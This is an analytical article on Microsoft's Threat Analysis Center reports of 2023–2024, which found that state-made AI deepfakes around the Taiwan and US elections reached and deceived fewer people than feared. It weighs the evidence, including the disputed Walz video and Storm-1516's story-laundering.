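# Microsoft's 2024 finding that AI deepfakes mattered less in elections than feared

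## The Microsoft team and what it expected of the 2024 elections

In 2024 the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), a team that tracks foreign states' attempts to sway opinion, reported that deepfakes from Russia, Iran and China had rarely reached or fooled many people. Simple forgeries and staged videos spread further. The team published its last election report on 23 October 2024, two weeks before the US presidential vote, so the finding concerns what circulated during the campaign, not the election result.

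MTAC first set out the finding in April, in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). It maintained the finding in October, in *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), after a run of fake videos about Kamala Harris. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the comparison with earlier fears, which some Microsoft employees had shared. In *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* (2024), he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that AI as a means of interference had so far proved "less impactful than many had feared", but added that the company did not know what the 48 days left before the election would bring.

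### What MTAC is and what it tracks

Microsoft (2022) announced in June of that year that it was buying Miburo, a firm whose researchers traced influence campaigns in 16 languages. It wanted analysts who could explain how foreign states combine propaganda with hacking. Miburo's founder, Clint Watts, joined Microsoft with the firm and was MTAC's general manager in 2024. The Council of Europe's profile *Clint Watts* describes him as a former US Army infantry officer and FBI special agent who also worked at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and wrote a 2018 book on online manipulation, *Messing With the Enemy*. The Milken Institute's profile, also titled *Clint Watts*, calls his Microsoft team the "Digital Threat Analysis Center" rather than MTAC. Smith said MTAC had dozens of staff.

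MTAC studies influence operations, which are overt or covert efforts by a state to shape what people in another country believe or do. Microsoft describes the team's work as monitoring and disrupting such campaigns and tracking malicious uses of AI, and it has a separate Digital Crimes Unit for cybercrime. MTAC's remit excludes fakes that American campaigns make about their opponents, hoaxers' pranks, and most fraud for private gain. It also excludes the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, probably the best-known election deepfake of that winter, because an American political consultant commissioned them. The remit does include private companies that work for a government, and many of the most persistent groups MTAC follows are such companies, according to Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats*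 (2025).

According to the same article, analysts look for accounts, websites and blogs that share techniques and infrastructure and push one message at one audience, and they treat each such cluster as a single "actor". They then judge the actor's impact on scale (how many people see or click), stakes (whether the topic and the moment are politically sensitive for the audience) and stickiness (how long the material lasts and how often people rework and reshare it). By that standard, MTAC estimates that about 5% of actors cause 95% of the impact. The article dates from August 2025, and the analysts may not have applied all three tests in the same way a year earlier. The 2024 reports mostly give views, impressions and levels of engagement. Those figures measure reach, and a person can watch or even share a video without believing it.

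### Deepfakes, cheap fakes and two kinds of meddling

A deepfake is video, audio or an image in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they did not. Typical examples are wholly synthetic videos of Vladimir Putin or Volodymyr Zelensky, which MTAC considered routine on social media by the spring of 2024. AI-enhanced content adds an AI-made part to authentic or conventionally made material. Smith wrote in Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024) that one Russian state-sponsored operation spliced fake audio into excerpts of real news videos. A cheap fake, such as an invented news story with a real outlet's logo on it, needs no AI. MTAC calls these "simple digital forgeries".

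These categories overlap. A cloned voice over real footage is AI-enhanced, but it also makes a person seem to say something they never said, as a deepfake does. MTAC used both terms in October 2024 for one video of Harris. So the scope of a claim such as "deepfakes had little reach" depends on whether the writer counts only wholly synthetic video as deepfakes.

MTAC also distinguishes election influence from election interference, using definitions from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's 2021 report on the 2020 election defined influence as overt and covert efforts by foreign governments, or people acting for them, to affect a US election directly or indirectly, including its candidates, parties, voters or political processes. Interference is the subset of influence that targets the technical side of an election,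 such as voter registration. Tampering with the voter rolls is therefore interference, while a fake video about a candidate is only influence. A single operation can involve both. In 2020 an Iranian group used voter details from a breached registration database to create the false impression that people had cast fraudulent ballots.

Microsoft does not always keep to the distinction between interference and influence when it addresses the public. *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* (2024) has "interference" in its headline but is largely about videos meant to discredit Harris, which would count as influence under ODNI's definitions.

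### The fears of 2023

Generative AI tools reached the general public in late 2022, and more than two billion people were due to have a chance to vote in national elections between November 2023 and the end of 2024. The fear, which MTAC later described and rejected, was that polished, wholly synthetic videos would cause mass deception or widespread confusion. Experts also warned of fabricated evidence of electoral fraud, and there was talk of the "first AI election", a phrase that The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026) looks back on. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Watts told a cybersecurity conference in September 2024, "The story a year ago was deepfakes in the election."

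Smith had a personal reason to take the danger seriously. In 2023 Microsoft's AI for Good Lab used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin. The voice sounded like his and the lips moved correctly, although he speaks no more than a few words of either language. He thought the videos would look genuine to someone who did not know him. Voters have watched a presidential candidate for years, however, so they may be harder to fool. The demonstration showed that convincing-looking fakes had become very cheap to make, but not that a large audience would believe them.

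Matt Masterson, who worked on information integrity for Democracy Forward, Microsoft's elections programme, also warned of the risks. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Masterson (2023) told senators on 8 November 2023 that elections faced "unprecedented threats" from states, cybercriminals and others, and that generative AI could amplify them. He was more measured about the fakes themselves. He pointed out that people have always altered photographs, but no longer needed Photoshop skills or a computer science degree to do it.

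### The report of 8 November 2023

On the day of Masterson's statement, MTAC issued its own baseline assessment, Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023). Very little of the five-page report is about AI.

The analysts began with the 2022 midterms, which had passed without an effective operation from Russia, Iran or China. They partly credited defensive measures by US institutions and technology companies, but they also thought congressional elections were a poor target, because a foreign operator has to understand local voters in hundreds of districts. The winner of the 2024 presidential election, however, would set American policy on Ukraine, Iran, the war in Gaza and Taiwan. MTAC therefore expected all three states to try to influence the race, possibly at the same time, which would be a first for a presidential election. It ranked Russia as the most committed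 and capable of the three.

MTAC named three trends for Russia. It expected groups friendly to the Kremlin to reuse accounts and outlets that already had an American audience. One network from a 2020 operation had turned to the new election within two weeks of the first primary debate, held in August 2023. MTAC also said that remnants of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation, which had owned the "troll farm" known from 2016, were still active, though their effect was uncertain. It covered generative AI last, in a paragraph of four sentences. It wrote that Russian actors had been putting out increasingly sophisticated multimedia content since at least July 2023, and it expected their methods to improve as the technology did.

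The example in that paragraph was videos that imitated the coverage of legitimate news outlets, with false stories about Ukraine and the war in Gaza. AI can help to make such videos but is not required, and by the following April MTAC was listing fake stories under spoofed media logos among the old tactics that worked better than AI. The word "deepfake" does not appear in the report. The analysts did not mention AI in their passages on Iran and China, though within six months they described groups linked to the Chinese state as skilled users of it.

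Hacking got more attention. MTAC expected the most sophisticated actors to break into accounts and time their leaks to drive press coverage. It was right, although the state that did this was Iran, whose hackers stole material from Donald Trump's campaign and sent it to people associated with Biden's campaign and to news organisations. MTAC was less accurate about the timing. It had expected Iran to act much closer to Election Day, but an Iranian group was already trying to get into a presidential campaign in June.

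The analysts thought the online world was harder to manipulate in 2023 than in 2016 because audiences had scattered across many platforms. The new fake personas they had detected had small followings, or large ones that were mostly fake. Both observations give reason to doubt that any single piece of content, whether or not AI made it, will deceive a whole electorate.

Microsoft executives Smith and Hutson presented the report in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*. Citing MTAC's assessment, they wrote that the coming year might bring "unprecedented challenges" for the protection of elections, and that states might combine traditional techniques with AI to threaten the integrity of electoral systems. MTAC's analysts had written that several states might act at once, but they had not used the word "unprecedented" and had given AI far less prominence.

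Smith and Hutson also announced five measures in the post, at least two of them because of deepfakes. These two were a service that lets campaigns digitally sign their images and videos so that others can check where they came from, and Microsoft's support for a Senate bill against deceptive AI in political advertising. The rest were an advisory team for campaigns, a support hub for election authorities and reliable voting information on Bing. None of this makes the warning insincere. But if Microsoft is remembered as having predicted a deepfake election, that is because of its executives. MTAC's forecast was closer to what the team later found.

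### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, announced a voluntary agreement at the Munich Security Conference. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers "convincing" AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. The companies made eight commitments to run through 2024, including one to try to detect such material on their own platforms. They acknowledged that "cheapfakes", which are made without AI, could serve similar purposes, but their commitments deal with AI content.

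Microsoft promised that MTAC and the AI for Good Lab would work on detecting election deepfakes, and it opened a web page where candidates could report fakes of themselves. By September, the lab was using image and video detection models that it had trained on about 200,000 examples of AI-generated and real content. Smith acknowledged that Microsoft also makes tools that can generate fakes and runs LinkedIn, where people can spread them.

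MTAC had begun tracking the use of AI by Russia, Iran and China before Munich. Watts said in September 2024 that his team had logged hundreds of cases over the previous 14 months, which puts the start of the log at about July 2023. The accord gave that work a public purpose and made detecting deepfakes a formal commitment for Microsoft, two months before MTAC reported that they were not the main problem. Press expectations were also falling. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted that by May major outlets were running headlines that AI had not yet upended the campaign.

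### The reports in order

MTAC published five reports on the US election and covered Taiwan's election in a separate report on East Asia. The dates given here are those of the reports. Microsoft's *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024) dates two of the US reports a day earlier, to 7 November 2023 and 8 August 2024, because it uses the dates of the company's blog posts.

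- **8 November 2023:** the baseline report, with Russia as the chief threat and generative AI as one trend among several.
- **4 April 2024:** *Same targets, new playbooks*, the separate East Asia report, which took in Chinese AI content around Taiwan's January election.
- **17 April 2024:** the second US report, in which MTAC first stated its finding on deepfakes.
- **9 August 2024:** Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, the third, on Iran's entry and the return of many groups to simple manipulation.
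- **17 September 2024:** *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts*, the fourth, on Russia's turn against the Harris campaign.
- **23 October 2024:** the fifth and last, on all three states in the final weeks before the vote.

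## Taiwan's election and the two reports of April 2024

Taiwan elected a president and a parliament on 13 January 2024. *Same targets, new playbooks*, Microsoft's East Asia report of 4 April, described the campaign as the first time MTAC had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election, which people had feared the year before. Much of the press treated the report as a warning. The second US report, with MTAC's verdict on deepfakes, followed on 17 April.

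### Fake voices, presenters and memes in Taiwan

The most prolific user of AI content was Spamouflage (which MTAC then called Storm-1376), a network of fake accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Its main target was William Lai, the presidential candidate of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing opposes.

On election day the network posted videos with voice recordings in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the remaining candidates. Gou had run as an independent and dropped out in November. He had made no such endorsement, so MTAC judged that AI had probably made the voice. But a mimic or a skilled editor could also have faked the recordings. YouTube acted before many users had seen the videos, so the episode is a poor test of whether voters would have believed them.

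A letter with Gou's name on it, endorsing the same candidate, had spread online two days earlier. The letter seems to have come from Taiwan, although MTAC describes it beside the audio and a reader could easily take both for Chinese work. Wu, Lin and Chung reported in *Gou's office says it could take legal action over letter* that it backed Hou You-yi of the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, and that a Taiwanese businessman, John Hsuan, said it had "passed through his hands". Hsuan believed it expressed what Gou wanted to say. Gou's office accused him of fabrication. Storm-1376's audio may therefore have repeated a hoax that began in Taiwan.

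The network also used AI-generated news anchors, made with CapCut, a video tool from TikTok's owner ByteDance. It had used them since at least February 2023 but did so more often before the vote. *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, an analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center (Li, 2024), described an AI video of this type in which a female host repeated decade-old rumours that Lai had mistresses and children by them. Her lip movements and the blurred objects behind her showed that the video was AI-generated. The fact-checkers found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had published their first post in the same four months of 2022, and they had published almost nothing else.

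Other virtual hosts read aloud from a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, a 318-page collection of baseless rumours. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars* (2024) counted at least 490 YouTube videos about the document in the week of 4 to 10 January. YouTube then suspended the channels.

In December, Storm-1376 also promoted a series of AI-generated memes that counted down the days to the DPP's removal from power and accused Lai of embezzling money from an infrastructure programme. AI had made the images easy to produce, but their captions addressed Taiwanese voters in simplified Chinese characters, which are used in mainland China but not in Taiwan.

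ASPI thought all this had probably made little difference, though it conceded that the effect was hard to assess. Lai won, which suggests that Beijing did not get what it wanted. But the DPP lost its majority in parliament, which ASPI attributed mainly to domestic discontent.

Taiwan's fact-checkers had closer evidence. Three weeks before the vote, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* reported that cheap fakes were still the most common form of audiovisual disinformation about the election. A year later, 邱, 李 and colleagues (2025) judged in the centre's *2024 年臺灣與美國總統大選的不實訊息觀察* that two faked recordings of candidates' voices had had limited effect. Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party, the supposed speaker in one, denied it at once. In the other, Lai appeared to attack his own party, which made no sense. They also thought AI fakes did better on themes connected with China's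 actions towards Taiwan.

A video that needed no AI spread much further, passing a million views after the election. It combined 28 clips that supposedly showed vote-rigging. The centre's reporters identified the polling stations in 16 of them. In two, the supposed hidden compartment was the base of a ballot box, and the other 14 showed ordinary counting errors that officials or observers had corrected. 邱 and colleagues saw signs of Chinese involvement in the rigging rumours generally but did not trace this video to a state.

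Crude forgeries can look more successful than they are. A fake DNA test purporting to show that Lai had an illegitimate child drew nearly 20,000 mentions online, but ASPI attributed those mentions to inauthentic accounts, so the count measures the network's activity rather than how many Taiwanese people noticed the claim.

### The East Asia report as a warning

MTAC covered this material under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". The analysts wrote that the campaigns had resonated to varying degrees and that no single formula reliably engaged an audience. They forecast that China would "at a minimum" create and amplify AI content around the coming elections in India, South Korea and the United States. They considered the effect on audiences low, but added that China's experiments might prove effective "down the line".

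The headlines mostly kept the first half. Firstpost's *China will disrupt elections in India, US & South Korea using AI* (2024) predicted that China would disrupt the vote, whereas Microsoft had predicted that it would publish content. The Record's *Chinese hackers are using AI to inflame social tensions in US* called the people who made the memes hackers, although they were propagandists whose work required no hacking. Hong Kong Free Press' *China using AI to divide voters in US ahead of presidential election* (2024), a news agency story, stayed closer to the original by describing an aim. Both The Record and Hong Kong Free Press reported further down that there was little evidence that anyone's opinion had changed.

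Thubron wrote in *Microsoft issues warning on China's use of generative AI* that Microsoft was calling the Taiwanese election a "dry run" for elections elsewhere, and Firstpost attributed the same idea to the company. The phrase went further than Microsoft had, and appears in neither its report nor the accompanying blog post.

However, that post did invite some of the coverage. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* opens with fake accounts that poll American voters on what divides them, "possibly" to influence the presidential election. It doesn't mention that there is little evidence of success until the end of the second of its three key findings. As in November 2023, the company's public message was more alarming than its analysts' assessment.

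Some of what was forecast for "down the line" has now happened in Taiwan. BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter investigated a network with links to China that had published more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP in the year before the local elections of November 2026. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) reports that the videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the last four months of the campaign. The most widely shared deepfake put the face of Puma Shen, who was running for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Simplified characters again helped expose the accounts.

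These fakes plainly reached many people, but it is harder to tell whether they persuaded anyone. Some were mockery that a viewer could enjoy while knowing it was fake, such as Lai in a McDonald's uniform. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) cites the research group Doublethink Lab's figure of more than 25 million views for posts from 100 accounts, but this covers posts in general, not AI fakes specifically.

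### The verdict of 17 April

In its second US report, Microsoft concluded that the fears of 2023 had not come true so far. AI content from states had rarely reached many people on social media, and the analysts had seen it deceive an audience in only a few cases. News stories with spoofed logos, a simpler kind of fake typical of Russia, got "several times more views and shares" than any fully synthetic AI video the analysts had assessed.

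This comparison leaves out AI-enhanced content, which MTAC considered more effective than fully synthetic video. It includes no figures, and the wording leaves unclear whether a single forged story or the stories together beat the best synthetic video.

The low reach of AI content had at least one large exception. ASPI had reported in January that a separate network of Chinese origin, which used AI-generated figures and voice-overs on YouTube, had attracted just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Its videos claimed, for example, that China was winning the technology war with the United States. They are weak evidence about deepfakes of politicians, but they show that AI-made propaganda can find a very large audience.

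The two April reports are consistent. In the first, MTAC said that China was using more AI and would continue to do so. In the second, it said that such content seldom worked, as it had already said about China in the first. When it wrote on 17 April that Chinese groups used AI "effectively" to create images, memes and videos, it was describing how they made content, not whether it influenced people. The reports also differ in scope. The East Asia report covers memes, still pictures and presenters who do not impersonate anyone, whereas the later verdict is mainly about polished video. A successful meme campaign would have been stronger evidence against the first report's heading than against the second's verdict.

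### When AI content works

MTAC did not conclude that AI fakes always fail. It named five conditions that make them more likely to succeed.

MTAC argued that AI-enhanced content works better than entirely AI-generated content. Fully synthetic videos of Putin or Zelensky use sophisticated technology, but they are unconvincing and viewers debunk them quickly, because nearly everything in the picture is fabricated. Adding a little AI audio to authentic footage is cheaper and leaves less to find fault with. The Taiwanese campaign had produced a good example, though MTAC does not mention it. Someone dubbed a 2022 television interview with Rob Wittman, a US congressman, so that he appeared to endorse Lai. The voice did not match his real one and was sometimes out of sync with his lips, but Li thought most Taiwanese viewers knew too little about him to notice.

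MTAC said that audio has consistently affected audiences more than video. Samples of a person's voice are easier to find, a convincing imitation takes less money and computing power, and listeners lack the visual clues that expose a fake video. MTAC's example was a recording in which the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss electoral fraud.

MTAC wrongly placed this recording in "the Slovak presidential election cycle". De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) explain in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that it surfaced two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. A legal silence period barred the media from discussing election developments at the time, which made the recording harder to rebut. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, put its audience in the tens of thousands.

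The mistake about the election does not affect MTAC's point about audio, but the case is weaker evidence for it than its fame suggests. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico despite leading in the polls, and some commentators called it the first election swung by deepfakes. De Nadal and Jančárik find this reductive. Distrustful Fico supporters had been less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half already believed stories about election manipulation. Prominent politicians also shared the clip. It may have confirmed what many listeners already thought without changing any votes.

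The third condition is a private setting. According to MTAC, crowds on social media are good at spotting fakes because somebody will recognise old footage or notice an oddity. A person who gets a phone call or a direct message has nobody else's opinion to go by. MTAC gave no specific incident as an example. Microsoft's accompanying blog post, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, also changes the condition to fakes that purport to come from a private setting. The Slovak recording purported to be a private conversation, but people encountered it on social networks as well as in chain emails, so it fits the blog post's version better than the report's.

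Crises also make deception easier, because people are frightened and the facts are not yet clear. MTAC pointed to the Maui wildfires of August 2023, when Chinese accounts published AI-generated pictures of the flames. Storm-1376 claimed in at least 31 languages that the US government had started the fires to test a "weather weapon". The example shows that propagandists believe people are easier to deceive in a crisis, but it doesn't show that they are right. In its post of 4 April, Microsoft had listed the Maui campaign among those with little evidence of success.

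Finally, fakes of lesser-known people should do better than fakes of famous ones. American voters have seen hundreds or thousands of videos of the presidential candidates and will notice when something is wrong. MTAC's example of a dangerous fake was one of a local election worker, whose voice they have probably never heard. The analysts extended the point to languages and regions that an audience knows less well. Wittman's dubbed interview fits, and so does the failure of the faked recordings of Ko and Lai, whom every Taiwanese voter knew. But those two recordings fit poorly with the condition about audio, because both used a cloned voice and neither had much effect.

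Real cases combine several conditions. The Slovak clip was audio, was passed off as a private recording and came out at a tense moment, so nobody can tell from it which of these mattered. MTAC said the five factors informed its assessment, but it had not tested them separately.

MTAC's blog post said it was "of critical note" that any sophisticated deepfake launched to influence the November election would probably be made with a tool that had not yet reached the market. The analysts were describing what states had managed with the tools of 2023 and early 2024, and more than six months of the campaign remained. They still expected the simplest manipulations to have the most impact, but they did not claim to know what newer tools would make possible.

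### How much the log can support

MTAC said it had created a process for assessing how foreign manipulators use AI, worked with three other Microsoft teams to identify, triage and analyse cases, and "logged incidents" across a range of manipulation types. Neither April report includes the log or the number of entries, although Watts spoke of hundreds that September. MTAC did not define "much reach" or explain how it recognised genuine deception. Without totals for each kind of fake, readers cannot work out what share of AI fakes found an audience or whether cheap fakes were more likely to find one, and most forgeries of either kind may reach almost no one.

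The way the analysts found their cases could also have biased the comparison. If they noticed cheap fakes because these had gone viral, and AI fakes because they were already watching the accounts that posted them, the cheap fakes would look more successful even if both kinds had the same chance of success. The log would also omit any fake that nobody recognised as fake. And if AI content is most convincing in private messages, an outside team is least able to see it where it works best. De Nadal and Jančárik raise a similar objection to researchers who play down deepfakes because misinformation has limited reach, arguing that encrypted apps hide much of the traffic.

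Microsoft's business interests are another reason to want the data. The company sells AI and also polices its misuse. With OpenAI, for example, it disabled accounts that a North Korean hacking group had used to research targets and draft phishing messages. A finding that AI fakes seldom work is convenient for such a company. But Microsoft had also just promised at Munich to detect election deepfakes, a service that would look more valuable if they were rampant, so its interests were mixed. Its account of Taiwan was also incomplete in a way that happened to suit an American AI company. The only tool it named there was CapCut, a Chinese product, while ASPI also identified an avatar from D-ID, a US firm.

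These gaps most weaken the claims that logo forgeries got "several times" the views and that audio is more effective than video, along with any claims about private channels. They weaken the central claim, that deepfakes mattered less than feared, much less, because a polished video that deceived a large part of an electorate would have been hard to miss. Fact-checkers and the candidate it harmed would have had good reason to draw attention to it. In Taiwan, ASPI and the local fact-checkers, who don't have Microsoft's commercial interests, looked at the same campaign and also found little effect.

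## The fake videos about Harris and Walz

In its third election report, in August 2024, MTAC said that nearly all the groups it followed had tried to use AI content, but that many had recently "pivoted back" to methods that had worked before, such as simple digital manipulation and false stories under a trusted logo. MTAC described only one Russian AI video, a 30-second clip of immigrant zombies massing at the southern US border, and did not give its view count. Rybar, a Russian military-blogging collective, had posted the clip through an account called "TEXASvsUSA".

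Watts explained the retreat at a cybersecurity conference in September. According to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*, he said all the Russian groups had tried deepfakes and then gone back to their "greatest hits", which included small manipulations of video. He concluded from his team's log of hundreds of AI uses that AI let propagandists make more disinformation, but not necessarily good disinformation. He said video was the hardest medium because AI-generated video still lacked the cultural context that AI-generated text had gained. He had never seen an AI-generated story catch on.

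In one failed experiment, a Russian "documentary" attacked the Paris Olympics in an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's voice. By MTAC's reasoning, a cloned voice should have done better than a synthetic face, though Cruise is so famous that many listeners could have noticed something wrong. Breaking Defense counted the campaign as a failure because it did not derail the Games, but no simple edit made without AI would have derailed them either.

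The Russians were still using AI. On 23 September, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) reported that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video. How much of it Russia had released and how far it had spread varied. Watts's remarks are therefore best read as a claim about deepfakes. He also called foreign-language text the most overlooked use of AI.

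### How Storm-1516 launders a story

MTAC considered Storm-1516 the most effective Russian group of the summer. In late April, the group had shifted its focus from Ukraine to the US election, using videos of fake journalists and whistleblowers. PolitiFact reported that researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub had linked at least 52 false stories to the group between August 2023 and early October 2024.

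On 25 September 2024, for example, Storm-1516 released a video interview in which someone posing as a park ranger claimed that Harris had killed an endangered rhino in Zambia. It appeared on a new YouTube channel that had no other videos. A website from the group's earlier operations then repeated the story and linked to the video, and a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT promoted the story on social media with a link to the website. This made a single invented story seem to have several sources.

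MTAC thought the video was scripted and unconvincing. It believed the group was better at building a superficial trail of evidence than at making videos that could survive scrutiny. If so, a more realistic video would have added little.

In May 2025, the French defence secretariat (SGDSN) published a study of 77 operations by Storm-1516, carried out by VIGINUM, its agency for tracking foreign digital interference. At least 12 of the operations concerned the US election. VIGINUM estimated that in more than half of the 77, the group had recruited people to play a witness, act in a scene or record a voice-over. Most of these amateurs just read out a script, and many of those in the English and French videos had strong Eastern European accents. The group also paid some accounts to post its stories and passed other stories through foreign news outlets.

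However, the French analysts also found that Storm-1516 had apparently used AI-generated voices or images since at least February 2024, which let its "whistleblowers" show their faces. The analysts cited a New York Times report that US intelligence believed one of the group's best-known videos, about a supposed CIA troll farm in Kyiv, had a synthetic voice. MTAC had used the same video in August to illustrate the group's methods, without mentioning AI. Storm-1516's successes therefore don't reliably show what propagandists can do without AI.

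### Three videos compared

In its October report, Microsoft gave figures for three videos that attacked the Democratic candidates.

| What the video shows | How its makers produced it | Reach reported by MTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Harris says Trump refused to "even die with dignity" | AI imitation of her voice | Tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent posted it |
| A woman says Harris paralysed her in a hit-and-run in 2011 | Actor playing the victim | Millions of impressions across social media |
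| A former student accuses Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault | Disputed | Nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours |

MTAC cited the hit-and-run video as evidence that traditional techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI. The group behind the video had spread the story through a supposed San Francisco local news site that was only days old, according to Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024).

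"Tens of thousands" can mean from 10,000 to 100,000, so the Walz video had roughly 50 to 500 times as many views as the AI-voiced Harris video. Even if the Walz video contained no AI, this ratio would not measure the disadvantage of using AI, because the videos differed in many other ways.

One difference was the subject. An accusation of sexual assault is more shocking than a tasteless remark, and this one reached an audience that had already heard similar claims. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* counted at least four separate claims about Walz that month. The first came on 5 October, when John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Russia, interviewed an anonymous "victim". On 13 October an X account called Black Insurrectionist began posting screenshots of supposed emails from another. The forgery was crude,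 with a text cursor visible in one screenshot, but the account's two dozen posts drew more than 33 million views, according to WIRED's *Russian Propaganda Unit Appears to Be Behind Spread of False Tim Walz* (2024), or about 1.4 million each. Researchers did not link the account to Russia, so it falls outside MTAC's remit.

The videos also differed in who spread them. The Washington Post (2024) found that the Walz video attracted little attention when an account in the name of Matthew Metro, a real former student, posted it on 16 October. Several hours later an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory repackaged it, and that post drew more than 5.4 million views in 22 hours. The reach of essentially the same fake thus depended on who shared it. Only an RT correspondent helped spread the AI-voiced Harris video.

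The figures also measure different things. Two count views on X, over different periods, while the hit-and-run figure covers several platforms. That figure may include views of posts about the story as well as views of the video, since the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign* attributes millions of views to right-leaning users' posts that cited it. The figure for the Walz video is uncertain too. WIRED put it at 4.3 million, and Microsoft (2024) changed "nearly 5 million" to "more than 5 million" in the blog post that accompanied MTAC's report.

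In that post, Watts discussed the AI-voiced Harris video, the rhino video and the Walz video, and wrote that most of them had received minimal engagement. The rhino video, which relied on an impersonator, therefore seems to have drawn little engagement too. Watts introduced it with a sentence about "AI-enhanced deepfake videos", although the report describes a staged interview, so people who read only the post would probably think it was an AI deepfake that failed.

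Other campaigns failed, and MTAC did not mention AI in describing them. In late September, Spamouflage, which MTAC by then called Taizi Flood, began attacking Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and a critic of China. It later promoted her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson. The accounts tagged politicians, celebrities and news outlets, but MTAC found "virtually no authentic engagement". Storm-1852, another group linked to China, did much better with short political videos, some with hundreds of thousands of views. Its operators built an audience by replying to comments, polling users and reposting other people's content. This suggests that distribution mattered at least as much as how a group made its content.

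### Was the Walz video a deepfake?

MTAC attributed the Walz video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence. It said the video showed signs of manipulation, but that researchers were unsure what kind and how much.

In an early test, WIRED ran the video through several deepfake detectors and concluded that AI had created it. Payne (2024) used several video and audio tools and reached the same conclusion in *AI-Generated Video Does NOT Provide Authentic Claim About Purported Sexual Assault Allegation*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories.

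Most of the forensic specialists who spoke to The Washington Post disagreed. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found no evidence of generative AI and thought the video was probably a cheap fake. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo said his students' analyses had found no clear evidence of AI either, and that face-swapping or artificial lip movements were unlikely. Oren Etzioni, whose non-profit TrueMedia makes a detection tool, thought the footage was real but found significant evidence of changes to the audio.

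For *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, Williams (2024) put the question to Farid again and to Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University in Wellington. Lensen thought the video was probably a deepfake, because the man's upper and lower teeth sometimes merged and his eyebrows moved at odd moments. Farid now found minor signs of AI in the audio but none in the face. Poor picture quality made the dispute harder to settle. Lensen said deepfake makers often use low resolution to hide flaws, while Farid had told the Post that the apparent distortions came from compression.

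The man's appearance is a good reason to doubt that the video used a face swap. The Post found the real Metro in Hawaii, and he said the man's teeth, hair, eyes and nose were all different from his. Anyone using AI to impersonate him would presumably have tried to copy his face. AI could still have invented a face or altered the voice, but the video most likely shows an actor, perhaps with the sound manipulated.

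The US government did not settle whether AI was used. In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), the intelligence agencies attributed the material to Russian influence actors and mentioned "several indicators of manipulation", without specifying AI. In December, the US Treasury accused a Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, of manipulating a video about an unnamed vice-presidential candidate (*Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*). The Treasury mentioned this separately from the organisation's use of generative AI, which hints that the video was faked without AI but does not prove it.

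Later accounts differ on whether the video was made with AI. VIGINUM called it a "probable deepfake" and suggested that its makers had used Metro's likeness. It cited the Post's article, although most of the experts in that article had found no AI. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, eventually classed the video as a cheap fake.

Whether AI altered the voice in the Walz video matters because that video has the highest specific view count in MTAC's October report. If AI did alter it, the video was AI-enhanced, and one of Russia's most successful fakes of the campaign counts against MTAC's contrast. The video would still fit MTAC's view that a little AI works better than a wholly synthetic video, but the contrast would then depend heavily on the hit-and-run video, which ODNI also judged to be staged.

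### AI behind the scenes

These operations also used AI in ways that video view counts don't measure. Storm-2035, an Iranian network, ran four websites that posed as American news outlets, each publishing about eight articles a week by October. One of them, Nio Thinker, insulted Trump for liberal readers, while another, Savannah Time, claimed to be a conservative local paper. MTAC concluded from the pages' source code and the articles that the operators were probably using AI tools to write headlines and keywords, and to rephrase articles stolen from US publications. The rephrasing hid the source and helped attract traffic from search engines. As of August, MTAC had seen no significant promotion of the sites on social media, so AI had saved the operators work but had not necessarily brought them readers.

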